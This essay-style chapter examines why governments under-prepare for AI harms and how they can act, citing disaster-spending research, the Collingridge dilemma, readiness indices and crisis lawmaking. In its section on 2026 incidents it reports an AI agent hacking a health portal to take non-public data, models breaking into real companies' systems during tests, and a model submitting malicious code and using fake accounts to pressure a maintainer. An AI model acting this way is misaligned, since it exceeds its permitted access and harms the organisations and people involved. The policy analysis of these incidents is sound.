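Elections may explain part of the failure to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Preparedness spending, such as money for flood control, brought no measurable gain. Relief spending won votes only when the money went directly to individuals.

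The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in four steps:

1. They compared each county's disaster damage with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. They accounted for earlier damage, relief spending, and lasting differences between counties. On average, 1% more preparedness spending went with 0.105% less damage.
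2. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so a 0.105% reduction was worth $49.4 million.
3. Adding 1% to preparedness spending cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented 49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37 of damage in one election cycle.
4. Flood barriers keep working after the next election, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, or 26% and 17% over four years. The total saving per dollar is then

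7.37 / (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15

The published margin of error on the 0.105% figure is wide enough that the total saving could be from about $3 to $27 per dollar. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might save less. And it covers floods, storms and other natural disasters, so it doesn't show that a dollar spent on AI safeguards would save $15.

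Voters may also like prevention more than these election results suggest. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures.

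Both findings can be true. Voters may not know whom to thank for preventing a flood, because a flood that never happened gets no news coverage, while relief cheques arrive when the disaster is in the news. Legislators also seem to misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which voters wanted more of both, but legislators were more willing to fund relief. Politicians who prepare for AI may therefore have to publicise the work themselves, for example by announcing how many hospitals can now restore their records after an attack.

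### Waiting for evidence makes control harder

Even a government with willing voters has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer early, when nobody knows its effects. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s had worried most about dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time a technology's harms are clear, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

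The dilemma complicates the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence, because waiting also changes what a government can do. In 2023, a hospital could have refused to buy software that gave an AI agent wide access to its records. Once the hospital's billing, scheduling and staffing depend on the agent, removing it might disrupt patients' care.

Collingridge wanted governments to make decisions whose mistakes they could detect and correct easily, rather than try to guess better. For AI, that favours laws with a review date and contracts that let a hospital switch suppliers. It also counts against decisions nobody can reverse, such as releasing the weights of a model before testing it thoroughly.

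### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 gave governments clear evidence while the damage was still small. In one, somebody at OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, the agent hacked another's portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

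The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
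| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

If a rule had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the warning would have come about 26 days earlier. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, or the nine days the warning spent inside the government. Better monitoring by the company and a staffed emergency contact in government would have addressed those delays.

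By late May, the Australian government had published an advisory warning its agencies to expect a "vulnerability storm" and telling them to fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Tony Burke, the cyber security minister, promised another A$89.3 million over four years in *Securing Our Future*. But before the breach, Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report such an incident quickly.

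Ministers responded within weeks of the disclosure. By 25 September, they were considering mandatory breach reports under new laws from 2027, The Straits Times reported in *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November, they announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, including one to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model.

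These plans could still weaken. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on incident reports, which is only that the government "consider" making them mandatory. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders can't check whether the planned law would fix what went wrong.

Other break-ins drew a weaker response. In the four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Public bodies made mistakes too. In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained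 it.

American politicians responded to the summer's incidents with hearings, draft bills and September's voluntary accord. By early December, no government appeared to have brought a new binding duty into force in response to any of them. Five months is a short time to make a law, so this doesn't prove that governments will fail to act. But it fits the pattern in which warnings lead to advice and money, and binding rules come only after an embarrassing failure.

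Encouragingly, some governments have acted earlier on AI than governments did in previous cases. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models before one had occurred, and several countries set up institutes to test models. Few governments had done as much about risky mortgages by 2007. But California's law did not cover the July breach, which suggests that lawmakers had prepared for a much larger accident than the first one that happened.

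### Public opinion, campaign money and rivalry

Most Americans would probably welcome more caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

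People who tell pollsters they are worried about AI can still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, so politicians cannot tell from such polls how people will vote. The disaster research also suggests that voters may give little credit for a safeguard that works. Polls on whether people would change their vote over AI would be more useful to legislators than further polls on whether they are worried.

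Campaign money could have more influence because it is concentrated on the issue. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is divided, but the side seeking lighter rules started with far more money. Nobody has shown how much this spending changed any AI law.

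Governments also worry about helping a rival. A country that imposes costly rules alone may lose companies or military advantages, while others share the benefit of its caution. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that this worry overlooks accidents, because a country's gain from AI is only what remains after subtracting the harm AI causes.

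Suppose country A adopts advanced AI two years before country B. Each gains $100 billion a year from it, but A loses $40 billion a year to accidents and attacks, while B has better defences and loses $10 billion. When A has had AI for *t* years, its net gain is $60*t* billion and B's is $90(*t* − 2) billion. B catches up six years after A's adoption and then pulls ahead.

Jackson's argument gives a competitive government a selfish reason to protect its hospitals and power grid. The argument is weaker for limits on frontier development, because the country that slows down bears the disadvantages while every country shares the benefit. Jackson also assumes that the early leader cannot use its lead to stop others from catching up, but many officials fear that it can.

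### Measuring readiness for AI

Researchers have begun to build an equivalent of the health index for AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, divide a country's readiness into three parts:

- Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is the ability to respond during and just after a shock. Its indicators include stocks of medicines and how quickly organisations install software patches.
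- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders.

They used the framework to assess Australia's resilience to cyber attacks and to chemical and biological attacks. They gave no overall score, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. For biological threats they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, but they found no cyber security index with equally useful detail.

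The trial recommended that Australian government agencies follow good cyber security practice more closely. About a year later, the Medicare portal turned out to have a flaw that let an AI agent in without a password. This supports the framework, but most governments would benefit from the same advice, so it is weak evidence that the framework can distinguish strong countries from weak ones.

Two better-known indices focus instead on how ready countries are to use AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies, mostly measures how well placed a country is to adopt AI and benefit from it. It combines digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranked 188 governments on how well they could use AI in public services. The United States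 came first, as it had in the health index.

A country that scores high on either index could even be more exposed to attacks. A country that runs its hospitals, tax office and courts on AI will rank well for adoption, but it also has more systems for an attacker to disrupt.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI*, published by Elon University in 2026, reports the views of 386 technology experts. Asked about a time when AI is much more advanced, 45% expected people to be only a little resilient or not at all, and about half were more hopeful. The experts were not a random sample, and "resilient" could mean keeping a job to one person and resisting propaganda to another, so the survey is better evidence of divided opinion among these experts than of how ready society is.

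| Measure | What it mainly measures | Known test against harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | Exposure to attacks and ability to cope and adapt | None, and only a trial for Australia |
| IMF index | Ability to adopt AI and benefit from it | None |
| Oxford Insights index | Governments' ability to use AI | None |
| Elon University survey | Experts' expectations | None |

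Validating any of these measures will take years. Researchers would have to record countries' scores before a wave of attacks and then compare them with the damage each country suffered. As the pandemic showed, such comparisons could mislead when countries report differently. Japan requires companies to report data breaches, so it might look less secure than a country that doesn't count them. Researchers would have to adjust for reporting, as the later COVID-19 studies did, and wait until the attacks had reached most countries.

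Forecasts of particular policies would help governments and companies more than a general score, but they are scarce. Expert panels have spent much more effort predicting what AI will do than which laws will pass. Earlier AI laws give a rough guide to timing. If Australia's plan of November 2026 moved as fast as California's SB 53, its new duties would apply by November 2027. They would apply by September 2028 at the pace of New York's law, and by August 2030 at the pace of the EU's first bans. Ministers do not intend to introduce the law until 2027, so California's pace looks optimistic.

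### When a crisis produces good law quickly

Governments can move much faster after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments, including Cold War rivals, adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it came into force the following month. Governments could plausibly adopt a treaty on reporting serious AI incidents as quickly if an accident frightened several major powers at once.

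Speed can also produce bad law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, and the government later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that this went beyond what Congress had authorised.

Chatham House compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack. It concluded that lasting international rules are most likely when the problem is clear, all major powers suffer, technical experts have recognised authority, and suitable institutions already exist. The 2008 crisis met these conditions, since the leading economies all had failing banks and their central banks already worked together. The pandemic did not, because governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

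WannaCry may be the most useful comparison for AI. It infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. The attackers used a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks afterwards, but few international rules followed. The AI incidents of 2026 were smaller and mostly harmed individual organisations, so national reforms like Australia's are more likely than a treaty.

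Preparation can make a later response faster and better. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance and cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to sign. Governments could now draft a treaty on reporting AI incidents, agree on which events would trigger emergency powers, and decide how courts would supervise those powers.

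Some officials have begun to practise for AI crises. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyber attacks. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers lost most of their control over who had access.

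AI could help governments too, by comparing draft laws, summarising thousands of public comments or finding flaws in official websites. In October, Australia took several government sites offline and patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. But even with faster drafting, ministers, companies and voters would still have just as much to argue about, so debating a draft before the crisis would save far more time.
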